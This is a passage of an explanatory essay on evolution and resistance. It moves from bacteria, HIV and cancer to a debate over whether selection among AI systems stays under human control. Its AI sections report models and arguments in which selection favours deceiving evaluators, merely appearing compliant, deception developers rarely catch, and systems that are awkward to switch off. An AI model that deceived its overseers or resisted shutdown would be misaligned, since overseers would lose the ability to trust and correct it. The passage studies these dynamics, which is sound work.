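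The opposition on the plate was passive, since nobody changed the doses in response to the bacteria. But the experiment tested only mutation. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, a later study using a similar plate, notes that bacteria in hospitals also acquire ready-made resistance genes from one another.

### Drugs that fail and vaccines that last

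Outside the laboratory, resistance has defeated many drugs almost as thoroughly. Six years after penicillin came into use, it no longer worked on most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). For decades, chemists kept ahead by finding new antibiotics, but *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* reports that the supply has been dwindling since the 1970s.

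*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimated deaths linked to resistance from 520 million records, using statistical models for places without data. According to the summary in *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, 4.71 million people died in 2021 of infections that involved resistant bacteria. About 1.14 million of them would have survived if the bacteria had been treatable, and on current trends that number could reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. Among children under five, however, deaths linked to resistance fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because vaccination, hygiene and access to care improved.

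Weeds evolve more slowly because most have only about one generation a year. Farmers had sprayed the herbicide glyphosate for about two decades before anyone reported a resistant weed, in 1996. Dozens of species have since become resistant.

Vaccines also put pathogens under intense selection, yet most have kept working for decades. Kennedy and Read give two reasons. A vaccine acts before the infection has grown, so there are fewer pathogens to mutate and fewer chances for a partly resistant one to reach another person. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis cuts the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. A vaccine also attacks many targets at once. People who have had a tetanus booster carry about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and no two people have the same set. Measles virus and poliovirus can easily escape a single type of antibody in the laboratory,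 but neither has escaped its vaccine.

The exceptions support this explanation. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus overcame two generations of vaccines. In farmed fish, a single mutation stopped the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* from making several of the structures that the immune systems of vaccinated fish had learned to attack.

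No strain of smallpox ever emerged that could spread among vaccinated people, and the virus had no animal host. In a planned campaign, health workers searched for cases, which a rash made easy to recognise, and vaccinated the people around each patient before the virus could spread further. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The second disease to be eradicated this way was rinderpest, a cattle plague. Its vaccine gave lasting protection against every strain, and the United Nations declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

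COVID-19 vaccines were more vulnerable to viral evolution. Before mass vaccination began, Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, warned that the virus might evolve resistance and proposed using samples from the trials to judge which vaccines were most at risk. A year later the Omicron variant appeared, with more than 30 changes in the virus's surface spike protein. It infected many people who had been vaccinated or had recovered from earlier variants. The mRNA vaccines presented only the spike protein to the immune system and did not reliably stop infection, so they lacked much of what protects older vaccines from resistance. They still worked well against severe illness. Manufacturers updated them, but each update followed a variant that was already circulating.

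### The arithmetic of HIV

The number of changes needed for escape can decide who wins, and HIV is the clearest example. When the first HIV drugs were used one at a time, a single mutation was often enough for resistance, which evolved in nearly every patient within six months (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*).

Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, give the figures needed to see why. HIV copies its genes each time it infects a cell, with about three errors per 100,000 letters, and two-thirds of those errors replace one letter with another. A given letter therefore changes about twice in 100,000 copyings. There are three letters it could change to, so if they are equally likely, the chance *μ* of one particular change is about 1 in 150,000. In an untreated patient, the virus infects about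 *N* = 100 million cells a day. The number of newly infected cells in which *k* particular changes all happen at once is then

*Nμ*^*k* per day.

This underestimates the danger at the start of treatment, because some mutants exist before the drug is given. If each mutation lowers the virus's fitness by a fraction *c* without the drug, mutation adds mutants and selection removes them until they make up about *μ*/*c* of the population. Pennings (2012), in *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, sets *c* at 5 per cent, which makes the share about 1 in 7,500. If the mutations combine independently, *μ*/*c* replaces *μ* in the formula.

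| Particular changes needed | Newly infected cells if all happen in one copying | Counting mutants that exist before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 a day | 13,000 a day |
| 2 | One every 7 months | 2 a day |
| 3 | One every 92,000 years | One every 12 years |

Mutants that escape one drug therefore arise every day, and two drugs are not much of an obstacle if treatment starts when the patient has a large viral population. Three drugs make fully resistant virus rare enough for treatment to keep working for years, especially because treatment also reduces *N* and suppresses the single mutants.

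Doubling the population only doubles the supply of escape mutants, while each additional change required for escape divides it by thousands. The mutation rate matters more than population size because it is raised to the power *k*, the number of simultaneous changes required. A strain that mutates 100 times as fast would produce mutants with three simultaneous changes a million times as often. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* warns that fast-mutating bacteria can undermine drug combinations for this reason, and that in some studies combinations did no better than single drugs. Such strains arose repeatedly on Baym and colleagues' plates, but they became resistant no sooner than the others because mutants there could advance one step at a time.

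### How HIV still gets through

Patients' records don't fit the simple version of this arithmetic, in which treatment should fail only when the virus is resistant to all three drugs at once. Pennings cites a British study of 4,306 patients who began treatment between 1996 and 2003. After two years, 13 per cent had resistant virus, but only 1 per cent had virus resistant to three classes of drugs. In a trial that Feder and colleagues re-examined, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years: 35 to one drug, 36 to two and eight to all three.

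The virus had apparently evolved resistance in steps. Feder and colleagues suggest that drugs wear off at different speeds after a dose and reach some parts of the body better than others, so the virus may face only one effective drug at some times or in some tissues. Such a gap would let HIV evolve resistance to one drug at a time, much as the band with a moderate dose let Baym and colleagues' bacteria adapt before they reached a higher dose.

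The other drugs still help after the virus becomes resistant to one. Pennings estimates that a virus resistant to nevirapine leaves 1.017 descendants on average while the patient takes nevirapine with two other drugs, compared with 1.54 if the patient takes nevirapine alone. The formula for the survival of a new mutation gives one such virus about a 3 per cent chance of founding a lasting line in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. On this view, combinations work largely by keeping the viral population small and its growth slow.

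HIV treatment has since improved greatly. In samples from previously treated patients in Québec, the share of virus resistant to three classes of drugs fell from 28.4 per cent in 2001 to 6.9 per cent in 2011, according to *A Significant Reduction in the Frequency of HIV-1 Drug Resistance in Québec*. *Protein language model embeddings improve HIV drug resistance prediction* reports that 31.6 million people were on treatment in 2024, and that in many places they can expect to live nearly as long as anyone else. But 630,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses that year. Drugs can't remove HIV that lies dormant in long-lived cells, so treatment has controlled the virus without eliminating it.

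Doctors rarely use drug combinations to prevent resistance in ordinary bacterial infections. *Combination antimicrobial therapy to manage resistance* explains that the main danger there is that the drugs also select for resistance in the patient's other bacteria, which are not the target of treatment.

### Taking the drug away

Planners can also change the environment so that resistance becomes a disadvantage. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) collects cases where this worked. Malawi stopped using the malaria drug chloroquine in 1993, and the drug became effective again over the next ten years. In Vietnam, more than 80 per cent of malaria parasites resisted piperaquine when doctors switched to another drug in 2020, but almost none did a year and a half later.

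Resistance disappears only if it harms the organisms that carry it. British doctors cut prescriptions of sulfonamide antibiotics by 98 per cent during the 1990s, but resistance in *E. coli* did not fall. The resistance genes may not have harmed the bacteria, or may have been linked to useful genes. Farmers' continued use of the drugs may also have kept the resistance genes common. Pennings chose success stories and warns that researchers may not publish failures, so the list doesn't show how often such measures work.

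Many of the successes depended on people acting together. A single farmer who stops using an antibiotic does little to change the conditions bacteria face across a country. Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin on all its farms in 1995, and the share of *Enterococcus* bacteria in chicken samples that were resistant fell from about 75 per cent to 20 per cent in two years. In New York in the early 1990s, nearly one in five tuberculosis cases resisted several drugs. The city hired more staff, improved infection control in hospitals and its main jail, and sent workers to watch patients take their medicine. Resistant cases then fell faster than others, even though more patients were taking their drugs regularly.

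### Using cancer's lack of foresight

Tumours evolve too. Doctors usually give as much of a drug as the patient can tolerate until it stops working, which kills the sensitive cells that compete with the resistant ones. Adaptive therapy instead keeps some sensitive cells alive. *Adaptive cancer therapy* explains that resistance probably takes up resources that a cell could otherwise use to grow, so when the drug stops, sensitive cells can outgrow resistant ones.

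In an invented example, one tumour cell in 10,000 is resistant to a drug. If the drug kills all the others and the resistant cells double every month, they need about 13 months to restore the tumour to its original size. If competition from surviving sensitive cells halves their growth rate, they need about 27 months.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, modelled this competition and used the model to plan treatment with the drug abiraterone. The trial enrolled men in whom abiraterone had already reduced PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, by at least half. Doctors then stopped the drug, restarted it when PSA returned to its original level, and stopped it again once PSA had halved.

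*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* gives the later results.

| | Adaptive dosing (17 men) | Standard dosing (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive dosing were off abiraterone 46 per cent of the time on average. Four were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months.

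The differences are striking, but the trial was small and not randomised. The men in the comparison group had chosen standard dosing, so they may have differed in other ways. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* describes larger trials in which patients took breaks from hormone treatment on a fixed schedule, with little or no benefit. Adaptive dosing may have worked better because it responds to each patient's tumour, though the fixed-schedule trials also used different drugs. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, found that adaptive dosing also improved control of ovarian cancer, again because resistant cells were less fit, but that approach still needs clinical trials.

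Adaptive dosing would be much less effective if a tumour could plan. The tumour would keep a large reserve of resistant cells during each break in treatment, accepting slower growth because the drug was likely to return. Selection reduces that reserve whenever resistance is a disadvantage, however many times the drug has returned.

### When foresight matters less

A large population can already contain variants that resist a new countermeasure. HIV patients usually carry mutants resistant to a particular drug before they take it, because the virus produces every single-letter change in its genome each day. When a single change is enough to escape, this variation can be almost as useful as foresight. Selection does much worse if escape takes several changes at once, or if planners change the environment again before a new variant can spread.

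People can also use knowledge of evolution to prepare for mutants they have not yet found. *HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995) argued that resistance mutations were inevitable but in principle predictable, and that doctors had to account for them when designing treatment. The virus could not prepare for combination therapy in the same way.

This advantage may be smaller against other kinds of selection. The HIV arithmetic assumes undirected copying errors, but engineers or language models can change many parts of a product at once and try to predict how an opponent will respond. Escape might then take one redesign rather than three chance mutations. On the other hand, a company can withdraw a product from all its users in a day, while doctors can't clear a virus from everyone it infects that quickly.

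Doctors also had unusually clear targets. They could measure HIV in the blood and recognise smallpox by its rash, while a platform may not measure the harm it causes. Hardly anyone wanted smallpox to survive, but Facebook's managers kept their ranking metric for the interactions it brought, even though they knew about its side effects. Farm antibiotics are a closer parallel to Facebook's metric, because farmers benefited from the drugs that selected for resistance. China banned colistin in pigs in 2017, and colistin resistance in *E. coli* from pigs fell from nearly 50 per cent in 2015 to under 5 per cent in 2018, though part of the fall came before the ban.

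## Would selection among AI systems stay under human control?

For now, people decide which AI models run and which ones developers build on. Selection among AI systems may therefore be more like breeding on a farm than like an infection, where doctors can make it harder for bacteria to reproduce but can't decide which ones do. Researchers disagree about whether this human control will keep unwanted traits from spreading.

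### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that it won't comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In this sense, a selfish agent spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The argument has five steps:

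1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble old ones. Developers modify existing models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
3. Some systems will spread more than others, because people copy what works or sells.
4. Competition will keep developers from holding out for safer systems, since those who do will lose to rivals who don't.
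5. Selection under these conditions tends to favour selfish traits.

On competition, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. On selfishness, Hendrycks argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better. He adds that people will tend to keep an agent that is awkward to switch off.

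AI development clearly meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal success, but so does dog breeding, which people control. By Price's equation, selection spreads any trait associated with having more copies, so honesty will spread if honest systems win more customers. Whether selection favors selfish systems therefore depends on what competition rewards. Developers since Deep Blue have been willing to give up transparency for performance, but an opaque model need not be selfish. Hendrycks's clearest examples of selfishness are animals whose breeding nobody controls, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by other males. His definition of selfishness is also very broad, since he says that an AI system that leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, even though its owner may have bought it for that purpose.

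The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that people who warned of AI catastrophe had no formal model of how it would happen, whereas climate scientists and epidemiologists have models that others can test. The complaint fits Hendrycks's paper fairly well, since it argues which way selection will push but doesn't estimate how strongly. Formal models have appeared since, but the first replies were about whether natural selection was the right comparison.

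### Is it more like breeding?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like the process that produced lions, the more that intelligent planners direct it. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people often chose docile animals to breed. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want AI systems to be obedient and helpful, so selection should favour those traits. Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish traits could evolve if AI systems went "feral", reproducing without human supervision.

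The Soviet fox experiment supports part of this. It produced its first friendly foxes after six generations, so direct selection for tameness can evidently work fast, as long as the breeder can recognise tameness.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried view, *Evolvable AI*, in PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think that even breeding could go wrong. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, explains that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make the systems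 harder to control. This contrast is slightly overstated, because breeders have also selected for tameness.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems could inherit improvements acquired during use, and could improve by design rather than by random mutation. This would make their evolution much faster, as it did in Lo and Zhao's comparison of mechanisms, but it doesn't determine the direction, and a faster process would also reach a good target sooner.

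### Where the two sides disagree

Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, condensed from a longer essay, and Müller and colleagues answered it. Both sides think evolution outside human control would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The table shows where they differ, based on Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and *What Does AI Want?* and on *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026).

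| Question | Müller and colleagues | Boudry |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still breeding if thousands of users copy and modify a model? | It is closer to an ecosystem, because nobody controls the whole | Yes. Dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders |
| Does selecting for intelligence weaken control? | It probably will, by closing the gap that control depends on | Not by itself. Chess programs became far stronger without becoming harder to control |
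| Does it matter that developers can judge only behaviour? | Yes, because tests can miss rare catastrophic failures | It is a risk, but breeders worked this way for thousands of years |
| Does deception by current models matter? | Yes, because it gives them leverage over people, however it arose | Models imitate deceptive people and have no interests of their own to serve |
| How urgent is the problem? | Governments should act now, because the worst outcome is the collapse of society | A Darwinian threat is not close, and excessive caution also does harm |

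The dispute about who counts as a breeder is partly about words. If users reward engaging systems, systems will become more engaging, whoever we call the breeder. Boudry accepts that this could do social harm, as cigarettes do, but says the harm would come from human intentions such as making a profit. This is less clear for side effects like the lost sleep in the earlier example of a video company, which intended to make a profit but neither intended nor measured the lost sleep.

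Boudry's chess comparison is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only move pieces on a board. Müller and colleagues' argument works even if no system desires power, as long as some useful systems are harder to control than others and people choose them anyway.

Müller and colleagues have the stronger case on testing. A model that passes all 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). At a million uses a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 failures daily. Dog breeders also missed hidden faults, but a dangerous dog harmed a few people at most, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults.

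Selection favours a deceptive system if deception leads to more copies of it, whatever the system itself has at stake. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, which makes deception a disadvantage. But this works only if they catch it often enough. Suppose a deceptive version wins 10 per cent more users than an honest one, but loses all of them if the developer finds out. The deceptive version would still have more users on average if the chance of discovery were below about 9 per cent, so selection would favour deception that developers rarely notice.

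Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want to replace the labels "breeder" and "ecosystem" with an assessment of each system. It would cover five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances without a person
- whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist and pass on
- how new variants arise
- which rewards or pressures select among them
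- what the system can reach in the outside world

This would make it possible to measure how Darwinian a process is, and a system might score high on one property and low on another. But Rana and Singh give no numerical cut-offs.

### AI systems that design their successors

Simple versions of the models Cowen asked for now exist. In the first, from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), AI systems write their own successors and people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. That allocation is each program's fitness. People can refuse to run a program, but they can't make it design a better successor.

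Harris finds that fitness need not rise. If every program in a line designs a slightly worse one, people have nothing better to switch to, and fitness can fall towards zero. When there are several lines, the winner is the program whose descendants keep producing good descendants, even if another line grows faster at first. Suppose two lines start equal, and one triples in the first generation and then stays the same size, while the other doubles every generation. The first leads by 3 to 2 after one generation, but the second leads by 4 to 3 after two and by 1,024 to 3 after ten.

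Harris proves that average fitness does approach the highest level the designs can reach if fitness has a ceiling and a further condition holds: every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on makes only exact copies of itself. The locked copies preserve each gain, and the best of them eventually outgrow everything less fit. An archive of old versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, preserves gains in much the same way.

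But the fittest programs may not be the ones people want. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its points from real ability and its points from deceiving evaluators. If ability can add at most 10 points and deception at most 3, a program needs the maximum of both to reach the highest possible fitness, 13. With locking, the population therefore ends up as able and as deceptive as the designs allow.

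This result assumes that ability and deception evolve independently and that their contributions add together. If deceiving evaluators took so much effort that ability suffered, or if evaluators often caught the deception, the fittest program might not deceive anyone. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how people or AI systems respond to each other.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, so that programs would gain no advantage from fooling a person. Programs could still exploit faults in the test, as one descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Harris also shows that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, expected benefit can fall without limit even while nearly all programs have high fitness.

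### When does it pay an AI system to help people?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit people even though helping reduces how much they can copy themselves. They divide AI activity into two kinds: aligned activity, which provides a service to people and takes up a share *c* of the resources a system could have used to copy itself, and self-directed activity, which puts all of those resources into copying.

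In the model, aligned activity helps a lineage (a family of systems that share a design) recover from disasters if people prefer to restore the systems that helped them. The members of a lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can bring them all down. Helping people gives a lineage no other advantage, because its rivals benefit just as much from a richer or larger human population.

Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, and *s* the chance that people restore an aligned system, so that they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *H* be how much people can restore and *A* how much a lineage can restore by itself. If a share *f* of a lineage's activity is aligned, its average logarithmic growth per generation is

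*p* ln[(1 − *s*)*H* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*H* + *A*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *fc*)],

where *m* is growth in a normal generation without any aligned activity. The share that grows fastest is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what a lineage loses by paying for help that self-directed systems sometimes get free, and the third reflects its ability to manage without people.

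The table uses a 2 per cent chance of failure and a cost of 10 per cent, as in one of Lo and Zhao's examples.

| How accurately people choose which systems to restore (*s*) | Aligned share if the lineage can't restore itself | Aligned share if it can restore a tenth as much as people can |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Restoration alone therefore sustains little aligned activity, and only if people judge AI behaviour very accurately. Rewarding the systems they favour in normal times works much better, and selection favours full alignment if the reward is at least *c*/(2*s* − 1) of normal growth. If people's accuracy (*s*) is 90 per cent and alignment reduces growth by 10 per cent (*c*), the reward has to be at least 12.5 per cent. This supports Boudry's view that customers' preferences can tame AI systems, as long as customers can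 tell which systems deserve the reward.

The formula also shows how long selection would take. With restoration alone and 95 per cent accuracy, a lineage with the best aligned share gains on a wholly self-directed one by about 1.1 per cent per generation on average. At that rate, it would take about 400 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. Lo and Zhao count a full round of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, as one generation, so this would take at least a century. With a 20 per cent reward and 90 per cent accuracy, a fully aligned lineage would need about 46 generations, or 11 to 46 years. If people later stopped giving rewards and restored all systems equally, a self-directed lineage could grow back from 1 per cent to half in about 45 generations. The fastest product updates take hours, but each involves much less than a full round of training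 and deployment.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which the incentive for AI systems to help people could disappear. If a lineage gets more protection from investing in its own recovery than from helping people, selection favors only self-reliance. Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human help is then worth less to each system. Checking how AI systems behave also burdens the people who do it, while everyone shares the benefit. In the model, these people have fewer children than those who don't check, and eventually die out.

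The last result is the least convincing because it depends on the assumption that careful evaluation is an inherited human trait that selection changes over human generations. A government can instead pay evaluators, although the question of who will pay is a real problem.

Selection can also favour some aligned activity but too little of it. If a fifth of AI activity is aligned and the rest is self-directed, AI benefits people overall only if each unit of aligned activity does more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. Stronger penalties don't always help. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluators make mistakes, genuine compliance wins only when penalties are moderate. Weak penalties don't deter self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones increase the advantage of merely appearing compliant.

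These findings follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real AI systems. Even the best aligned share depends on the assumed length of a generation. The model is more useful for showing which conditions matter. Selection favours aligned activity only if people direct their help accurately. If people help only by restoring AI systems, those systems must also be unable to recover well without that help. AI systems' dependence on people gives people some protection even when selection favours too little aligned activity. If the systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too, so in the model they can't drive the human population to zero.

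### When competition makes the choice

The hardest case to classify is one where people make every decision about which AI systems to copy, but competition leaves them few options. For example, a manager might prefer a careful system but choose a cheaper one because rivals have already done so.

Boudry argues that having many breeders makes a takeover by one selfish type less likely, because people want different things, as dog owners have bred for many purposes. This argument holds if the breeders' preferences differ. A thousand independent breeders may still select for the same traits if they are all under pressure to cut costs.

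Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how this could affect a trait that nobody is selecting for. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents calculated the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

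One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token they wrote and had no fine for wrong answers. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
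| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 of them lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that used 160 survived until the seventeenth. But agents that wrote less worked through fewer steps and made more mistakes, so accuracy collapsed even though it had no price in the market. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original agent. The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they had no memory and weren't told about the payments or their results.

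Selection was fast because each rewrite could make large changes to the instructions. On average, two agents went bankrupt per round, so about 50 replacements in a population of 20 were enough. The changes in the random market could have been due to chance, but rewriting seemed, if anything, to make answers longer and more accurate. If so, selection for fewer tokens had to overcome a tendency toward longer answers.

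The experiment shows that a market can spread a trait nobody asked for because it goes along with one the market rewards. It doesn't show that real markets would reward bad arithmetic, since customers who care about correct sums would soon notice and leave. They would have more trouble noticing that a contract had a subtle flaw, or that a system saved money by harming somebody else.

A company in the second market could have insisted on accurate agents, but it would have gone bankrupt, and its rivals would have carried on as before. Pilgrim and colleagues could have restored accuracy at any time by fining wrong answers. Control over what the market rewards therefore matters much more than control over each copying decision.

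Competition can also favour safer systems. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment. He points to models' improving scores on alignment tests, which are encouraging if the tests measure the right things. Boudry's case therefore depends on the ability to judge AI behaviour, which also decides the outcome in Harris's and Lo and Zhao's models.

Managers who expect a costly safeguard to ruin their firm may drop it early, but they may also support a rule that makes every rival keep it. Suppose a company would lose 5 per cent of its customers if it alone adopted a safety check, but none if all its rivals had to adopt it too. Its managers could then refuse to adopt the check voluntarily but support a law requiring it. Denmark's ban on avoparcin worked similarly, because no farmer had to give up the drug while competing with neighbours who still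 used it.
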